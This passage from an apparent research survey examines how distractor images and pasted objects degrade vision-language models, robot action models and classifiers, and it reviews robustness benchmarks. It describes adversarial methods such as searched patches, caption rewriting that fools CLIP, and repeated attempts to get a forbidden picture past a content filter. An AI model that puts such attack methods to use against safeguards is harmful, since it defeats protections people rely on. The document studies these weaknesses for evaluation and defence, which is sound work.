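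Bae and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning explains the loss in accuracy. They collected five responses to each question from the same model and ranked them by length, so that hard questions would not make long responses look worse. Adding objects to the picture lowered accuracy at all lengths but hardly changed how much the models wrote. By contrast, irrelevant sentences in the text of mathematics questions made the reasoning longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the extra length.

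For visual distractors, then, the content of a model's response seems to matter more than its length. This may be why listing objects one by one helped Qwen2.5-VL search crowded images, while asking Qwen3-VL to think step by step did not help with out-of-place objects.

### Whole images as distractors

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, used separate images as distractors. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, covering counting, size, position and other visual properties. Each question could be answered from one picture, which they mixed with up to five others. For example, a question might ask where a wineglass is, while the other pictures show different objects. To remove candidate distractors that could themselves support an answer, they used exact records of each scene's contents for one dataset and a vision-language model for three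 others. The fifth dataset came with its own distractors.

The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell by 3.7 percentage points with one irrelevant image and by 13.3 with five. Every question was repeated with the answer options in each possible rotation so that a preference for option A or B would not distort the result.

One possible cause is the length of the input, since five extra images give the language model many more embeddings to process. Black images of the same size, used instead of the irrelevant ones, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points with one image and 3.2 with five. Length therefore explains about a quarter of the loss with five irrelevant images, and their content explains the rest. The proportions varied by dataset. For Qwen2.5-VL, black images caused about three quarters as much loss as irrelevant ones on a set of counting questions, but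 only about a tenth as much on questions about where one object is relative to another.

Another possibility is that the models used the wrong picture to answer. When asked which of six images was relevant, LLaVA-OneVision chose correctly only 26% to 34% of the time, depending on the dataset, so choosing the right image is a serious problem for that model. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly at least 81% of the time. For questions about the sizes of rendered shapes, it chose the right image 99.4% of the time, yet its accuracy on those questions still fell by 20 points.

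The researchers then told Qwen2.5-VL which image to use. On average, this recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost with five distractors. When the model chose the right image itself and the researchers then removed the others, its accuracy recovered fully. Huynh and colleagues concluded that irrelevant images interfere with answering even when the relevant one has been identified.

Their detailed results suggest that selection plays a larger role than this average indicates. Naming the right image recovered about half of the loss on the two datasets where Qwen2.5-VL had lost the most. On the other three, accuracy was lower when the image was named. The prompt itself seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat, perhaps because it also worded the answer instructions differently. Even with a single distractor, it lowered the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly under every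 rotation from 64.9% to 52.5%. A prompt without this side effect might have recovered more of the loss.

A model that can pick out the relevant image when asked may also fail to rely on it when answering. Qwen2.5-VL could identify the relevant picture of rendered shapes almost perfectly, but its answers still improved a lot when it was told which picture was relevant.

### Following the interference through the model

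To find out how the irrelevant images affect the answer, Huynh's group used attention knockout, which cuts chosen connections inside a model while it runs. A knockout adds a term $m_{ij}$ to the calculation of the attention weight that position *i* in the input gives to position *j*:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}+m_{ij})}{\sum_n\exp(q_i\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d}+m_{in})}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors, each with *d* numbers. For most pairs, $m_{ij}$ is zero and changes nothing. To cut a connection, the researchers set $m_{ij}$ to minus infinity, which makes the connection's weight exactly zero. Position *i* then receives nothing directly from position *j* in that layer, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still one.

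The researchers applied this knockout to Qwen2.5-VL on two groups of questions: 2,323 that the model had answered correctly without distractors but not with five, and 4,118 that it had answered correctly both ways. A useful knockout should correct many answers in the first group while making few in the second group wrong. The table gives the results for layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28, numbered from 0.

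| Connection cut | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant images to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From irrelevant images to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From everything earlier in the input to each image | 10% | 57% |
| From irrelevant images to the position that produces the answer | 3% | 2% |

Cutting the link between the irrelevant images and the text fixed nearly as many failures as cutting those images off from everything. Cutting only their direct link to the answer had almost no effect. Information from the irrelevant images therefore seems to enter the embeddings of the question's words first and reach the answer through them. The attention weights fit this account. The relevant image received 57% to 66% of the question words' attention to images when there was one irrelevant image, and 23% to 39% when there were five.

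The low figure in the third row is weaker evidence that images don't contaminate one another. That knockout also cut the images, including the relevant one, off from the instructions at the start of the input. It spoiled 57% of the correct answers, so it must have disrupted normal processing. On one of the five datasets, it repaired slightly more failures than cutting the link to the text did.

The first two rows better show how much interference bypasses the text. Cutting the irrelevant images off from everything in all 28 layers at once repaired 76% of the failures, while cutting only their link to the text repaired 57%. Contaminated text therefore explains much of the damage in this model, but not all of it.

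This explanation also overlaps with failed selection. If information from the wrong pictures gets mixed into the question's words, the model has failed to select the right picture at that stage, even if it can name that picture when asked.

### Training a model to ignore the extra images

Knockouts are of little practical use as a defence, because someone has to know which images are irrelevant. Huynh and colleagues instead trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answers with and without distractors, using the loss

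$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{N\in\{1,2,4,8\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0\,\|\,p_N\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. In the second, $p_0$ is the model's probability distribution over the answer options when it sees only the relevant image, and $p_N$ is the distribution with *N* distractors. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical and grows as they diverge. The researchers treated $p_0$ as fixed, so the model could not reduce this penalty by making its answers without distractors worse. The number λ sets the strength of the second term.

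The training set had 12,708 questions, none from the five test datasets. With five distractors, the share of questions answered correctly under every rotation rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. Training on the same questions and distractors without the consistency term raised it to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from training with irrelevant images or from the additional training in general. A control trained on the relevant images alone would have separated these two explanations.

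The experiments are less informative about a traffic light pasted into a photograph of a bee. The image encoder normally processes each picture separately, so any mixing happens later, in the language model. When both objects are in one picture, the encoder processes them together and can mix their features before the language model receives them. Blocking attention from the traffic light's squares to the question would then not remove traffic light features that had already reached the bee's squares.

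### Robots with extra objects on the table

Distracting objects can also change what a robot does. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the can", and output movements for a robot arm. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) placed one to 12 household objects around the target in 6,000 simulated scenes, leaving out objects that would have made the instruction ambiguous.

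Success rates fell from 71% to 47% for the model π0, from 74% to 48% for CogACT and from 59% to 24% for SpatialVLA. In some failures, the robot seems to have mistaken one object for another. It picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon in one scene and a tin of meat instead of a soft drink can in another. But the extra objects were also physical obstacles. Depending on the model, the robot hit one of them in 68% to 87% of scenes, and an object could hide up to half of the target from the camera, so the overall drop doesn't measure visual confusion alone.

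The models often failed in different scenes. At least one of the three succeeded in about 67% of the scenes, compared with 48% for the best single model. One model's failure on an arrangement of objects therefore poorly predicts another's, even though the three have similar designs and training data.

Rasouli and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm controlled by π0. Training π0 on 45 more demonstrations of each skill, recorded with extra objects on the table, raised the success rate from 47% to 65%. This roughly doubled the number of demonstrations, so some of the improvement may have come simply from more data.

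Extra objects can also make a robot fail even when it chooses the right object. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) added three to five objects to a scene in which their own model had to move a banana or rotate a carrot. Its score fell by about 17 points out of 100 on the tasks it had trained on. The model still located the right object and attempted the right movement, but its grip became imprecise and the gripper sometimes closed on empty air.

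## What existing robustness benchmarks measure and miss

Most experiments so far used their own pictures and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. Public benchmarks make comparison easier because every model gets the same questions about the same pictures. But a benchmark tests only the kind of change its designers chose, and none of the established benchmark families pastes in ordinary objects selected because they cause errors.

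### Damaged pictures

ImageNet-C, published in 2019, applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as pixelation to ImageNet photographs, at five strengths. The object and its label stay the same. To compare classifiers, researchers add up a model's error rates *E* over all the strengths *s* of a corruption *c* and divide by the same sum for a reference model, originally AlexNet:

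$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

A low average error across all corruptions shows that a model still recognises objects in poor-quality pictures. It is weak evidence of how the model handles pasted objects, because blurring a photograph of a bee doesn't add an unrelated object, such as a traffic light.

For newer models, a good score on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence even of robustness to corrupted images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similarly damaged pictures in LAION-400M, a collection of web images of the kind used for training. A model trained on such data may do well on blurred pictures because it has seen many of them. They designed six stranger distortions and compared how 40 models ranked on ImageNet-C and on the new benchmark. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about one pair of models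 in six changed order.

One of the six, called Stickers, resembles a copy/paste attack on a huge scale. It scatters 100 to 1,200 small natural patches over a photograph, hiding about 66% to 92% of the object. Unusually, the researchers also tested people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The best person was right 35.7% of the time, GPT-4o 36.5% and the best model 53.4%. Many of the models' errors are therefore ones that people make too, so they don't count as successful copy/paste attacks. The models may have done better than people by using bits of background that remained visible.

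*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested generative models with 49 kinds of image alteration, most of them at three strengths, for 133 settings in total. It did not change the wording of the questions. Mild glass blur, which distorts small details, lowered nine models' scores on MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6 points. Only three of the alterations add something to the picture (text, a watermark or a border).

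They also removed the pictures altogether. Average accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, many of which the models could apparently answer from the text. A model can therefore seem robust because it hardly uses the picture. To correct for this, the researchers divided the loss from each corruption by the loss from having no picture:

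$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}$$

On average, Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on MMMU-Pro with damaged pictures than with clean ones. Tests with inserted objects also need to check whether the model uses the image, since a pasted traffic light can't fool a model that ignores it.

### Changes too small to see

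RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, ranks them by their accuracy against attacks that may change every pixel, but only slightly. The attacker looks for the change δ that increases the model's loss *L* the most within a limit ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Adversarial benchmarks limit how much an attack can change each pixel, commonly to 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel's range. Because the attack searches for the model's weaknesses, a high score is much stronger evidence of robustness than a high score on a corruption test, but only for changes within the limit. Pasting a traffic light into an image exceeds that limit at almost every pixel it covers.

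Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran such attacks on LLaVA, a generative model. They replaced its CLIP encoder with encoders already trained at large scale on attacked images and captions. On a measure of agreement with human-written captions, LLaVA's captions under strong attack scored an average of 28 points higher with these encoders than with earlier robust ones.

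They also tried randomly transforming the image before an ordinary model processed it. This raised the model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, provided the attacker did not know about the transformation. The defence works by disrupting a delicate pattern of pixels, so it would probably do much less against a natural patch. Casper and colleagues chose patches that worked at random positions in many photographs, and an object such as a cat is still recognisable after a small distortion.

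### Photographs that are hard without editing

ImageNet-A consists of unedited photographs of ImageNet objects in scenes strange enough to fool most classifiers of its time. ObjectNet consists of photographs of objects taken against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints. High scores on these sets show that a model can cope with unusual settings and angles, and traces of editing can't have caused its errors. But it is rarely possible to determine from an unedited photograph what caused a mistake. A classifier may miss a bee because the bee is small, badly lit, seen from behind or next to something misleading, and the sets have no second photograph that differs in only one of these ways.

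Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, came closer to isolating a cause. They cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and placed them on backgrounds from other photographs, whose own objects they had covered up. As a control, they used backgrounds from other photographs of the same class, which leaves the same traces of cutting and pasting. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet was right 82.3% of the time with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. The six-point difference comes from the background's class. The difference was 8 to 14 points for the other ImageNet-trained models.

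### Questions about absent objects

POPE and AMBER test whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a photograph, and AMBER also covers attributes and relations. HallusionBench tests models on illusions and figures, with groups of related questions as controls. These benchmarks mainly measure whether a model reports things that the picture doesn't show.

Li and colleagues compared existing benchmarks with their own, ORIC, and concluded that only ORIC deliberately asks about objects that clash with the scene. Their measurements support this for POPE. They used CLIP to score how well an object's name matches a photograph, multiplying the cosine similarity by 100. In a set of 50 POPE questions, objects that were present scored 23.83 on average and absent ones 20.18. After they rewrote the questions, present objects averaged 20.77 and absent ones 22.87. A model that relied on the general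 look of the scene would therefore tend to be right on the original questions and wrong on the rewritten ones, which helps explain why the models' scores fell so far between the two sets.

A model that correctly answers a POPE-style question about an absent object may still get another question about the same object wrong. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) changed the wording of questions instead of the pictures. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly when asked directly whether a person was present, but a question that assumed there was one led it to accept that premise, even though the photograph contained no misleading object.

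### Changing the caption or changing the picture

Compositional benchmarks test whether a model understands how the parts of a scene fit together. They are relevant because binding failures are one suspected cause of copy/paste errors, but most of these benchmarks alter the text rather than the image.

*Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a baby sitting on a bed. CLIP may score the caption "a bed is sitting on a baby" higher than the correct one. Here the photograph stays the same and two nouns in the caption are swapped. A copy/paste attack would instead keep the candidate captions and paste another object into the photograph, chosen so that CLIP preferred a caption naming something that isn't there.

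ARO and SugarCrepe also keep the picture and change the caption. ARO rearranges words, while SugarCrepe uses a language model to write more natural wrong captions. Each Winoground example has two captions made of the same words and a picture for each, but the pictures were found separately, so they can differ in almost everything.

Ahn's group went further than a fixed list of wrong captions and searched for ones that deceive the model. They had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite captions of COCO photographs and measured success as

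$$R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i^{c}\,s_i^{u}\,s_i^{d}\,s_i^{a}$$

Each *s* is 1 if the new caption for photograph *i* meets a condition and 0 otherwise. The conditions are that CLIP scores the new caption as a better match for the photograph than the original ($s^c$), the two captions differ in meaning according to separate language models ($s^u$), the edit is short ($s^d$), and the edit follows rules such as not simply adding "not" ($s^a$).

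With one attempt per photograph, Llama succeeded for 6.9% of photographs. A single attempt with instructions adapted from SugarCrepe succeeded for only 2.4%. After Llama was trained on its own successful captions and given four attempts per photograph, it succeeded for 42.1%. A search aimed at NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to reject captions with swapped words, still succeeded for 40.8%, so training against a known kind of edit gave little protection once the language model could look for others.

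Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, changed the picture as well. They generated 80 detailed scenes and made 1,776 edited versions, each with one difference, such as a red tin that becomes blue. About 8% of the pixels change on average, compared with 97% in benchmarks that pair separate pictures. A model must match both pictures to their captions. If *a* and *d* are its similarity scores for the two correct pairings and *b* and *c* are those for the two wrong ones, it passes when

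$$\min(a,d)>\max(b,c)$$

Random scores would pass one in six CompoSET items, or 16.7%. All 22 contrastive encoders did worse, and the best passed 13.9%. This weakness did not show up in caption benchmarks. Of the 14 encoders that Delisle and Perona list in detail, CLoVe, which was trained on altered captions, had the highest SugarCrepe score, at 84.9%, but passed only 5.5% of the CompoSET items.

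An encoder can score below chance because it barely responds to the edit, not because it favors wrong pairings. The two pictures then get nearly the same scores and match the same caption best, so the encoder fails an item that random guessing would sometimes get right.

This also limits what CompoSET can show about pasted objects. CompoSET rewards a model for changing its answer after a small edit, but a copy/paste attack succeeds when the model changes its answer to a false one. An encoder that is insensitive to small changes could fail CompoSET and still be hard to fool with a small pasted object.

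### Scores that do not carry over

Sun and colleagues' Distract-Bench provides the best direct comparison between families because it tests the same models on damaged pictures and on pictures with irrelevant additions. Reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL responded to damage much as the original models did. Across eight existing benchmarks, when both models in a pair had answered a question correctly on the clean picture, they were either both right or both wrong on the damaged one 91.1% of the time.

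Distractors hurt the reasoning models more than their counterparts, a difference that the corruption scores did not show. R1-OneVision was affected most, but the other five reasoning models also kept fewer of their correct answers than their counterparts did, by about 4.2 percentage points on average.

Even within one benchmark, a model's score on one kind of altered image may not predict its score on another. In LAION-C, a large CLIP transformer was right on 98.6% of images with a checkerboard of altered brightness, and a large BEiT transformer on 70.2%. On the benchmark's Stickers images, the CLIP model scored 22.4% and the BEiT model 43.8%.

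### Five criteria for a copy/paste benchmark

A benchmark for copy/paste attacks would have to add meaningful content, since noise and blank squares test other weaknesses. The addition must leave the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise the model may be right to change its answer. Researchers must search for combinations that fool the model, because random ones could easily miss rare failures. They must also test a matched control insertion, such as a blank patch, to rule out occlusion as the cause of the error. People must answer the same questions about the same altered images to show that they would not make the model's mistake.

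In the table, a dash means that a criterion does not apply because the test adds nothing to a picture.

| Test | Meaningful addition | Correct answer preserved | Combination searched for | Matched control | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, VLM-RobustBench | Rarely | Mostly | No | No | No |
| LAION-C Stickers | Yes | Yes, if still visible | No | No | Yes |
| Bounded pixel perturbations | No | Yes | Yes, for pixels | No | No |
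| ImageNet-A, ObjectNet | – | – | ImageNet-A only | – | – |
| Backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In one test | Yes | No |
| POPE, AMBER, HallusionBench | – | – | No | – | – |
| Winoground, ARO, SugarCrepe | – | – | No | – | – |
| CompoSET | Some edits | No | No | No | No |
| SNAFUE | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
| AutoHallusion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| ORIC | – | – | Partly | – | – |
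| Distract-Bench | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Experts checked images |

SNAFUE gets only "partly" for its control because the control does not isolate the effect of covering the host. AutoHallusion and Distract-Bench get "partly" for search because they chose additions that seemed likely to mislead, without trying many and keeping those that worked. Experts checked that Distract-Bench's distractors were irrelevant, but that does not measure how often the distractors mislead people.

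The backgrounds test comes closest to meeting all five criteria, but it replaces the whole setting instead of inserting one object, and the models it evaluated were classifiers from 2020 or earlier.

### How much rare combinations matter

One could object that searched combinations are too rare to matter in ordinary use, where nobody is choosing objects to confuse a model. Whether this is right depends on which kind of failure rate someone wants to know. Let *e*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if inserting *z* into picture *x* makes the model answer wrongly, and 0 otherwise. Three different rates follow:

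$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_z[e(x,z)]}_{\text{random insertion}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\max_z\mathbb{E}_x[e(x,z)]}_{\text{best single insertion}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_z e(x,z)\big]}_{\text{best insertion for each picture}}$$

The left rate is the average case, and the right rate is the worst case. The middle rate matters to an attacker who wants one object that works on many pictures.

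Xiao and colleagues' results show that an average score can hide how easily a well-chosen background misleads a model. For a ResNet50 trained on their nine classes, backgrounds from random classes lowered accuracy by 14.3 points compared with the control. The most misleading insect background made the same model label 52% of non-insect objects "insect", and 66.6% of non-insect objects got that label on at least one insect background. Across backgrounds of all classes, 87.5% of objects had at least one that made the model give the background's class. However, replacing a whole background is a much bigger change than adding a traffic light.

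For pasted objects, the best figures come from SNAFUE, whose patches worked reliably in 6.9% of cases between similar classes and 0.1% from clothing to traffic. Isolated errors were more common. Of the clothing patches, 54% fooled the classifier on at least one of 50 photographs, which implies an error rate of at least 1.1% over all the patched photographs. These patches came from a search, so the rate for random objects is probably much lower.

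The objection is therefore reasonable for the average case with classifiers. For generative models, nobody has measured how often an inserted image found by search succeeds. Random icons lowered one model's accuracy slightly, so inserted images may affect accuracy even when they aren't chosen by search.

Rare failures are much less reassuring when someone can keep trying. If each random insertion independently had a 0.1% chance of working, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A person trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter needs only one success. Rare combinations can also recur without an attacker. If a fixed camera faces a photocopier with a cat calendar above it, and that combination fools the model, the model will repeat the error in frame after frame, even if it does well on average across offices.

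The worst case that a benchmark reports is usually the worst item on a fixed list. In VLM-RobustBench, Qwen3-VL-30B lost 29.4 points on MMBench under the most harmful of the 133 settings, while its average loss works out to about 1.7 points. The larger figure is useful, but it doesn't measure the effect of alterations outside the list. A worst-case claim about natural objects would need a search good enough to find the failures that exist, and SNAFUE failed to find some of the triggers planted to test it.
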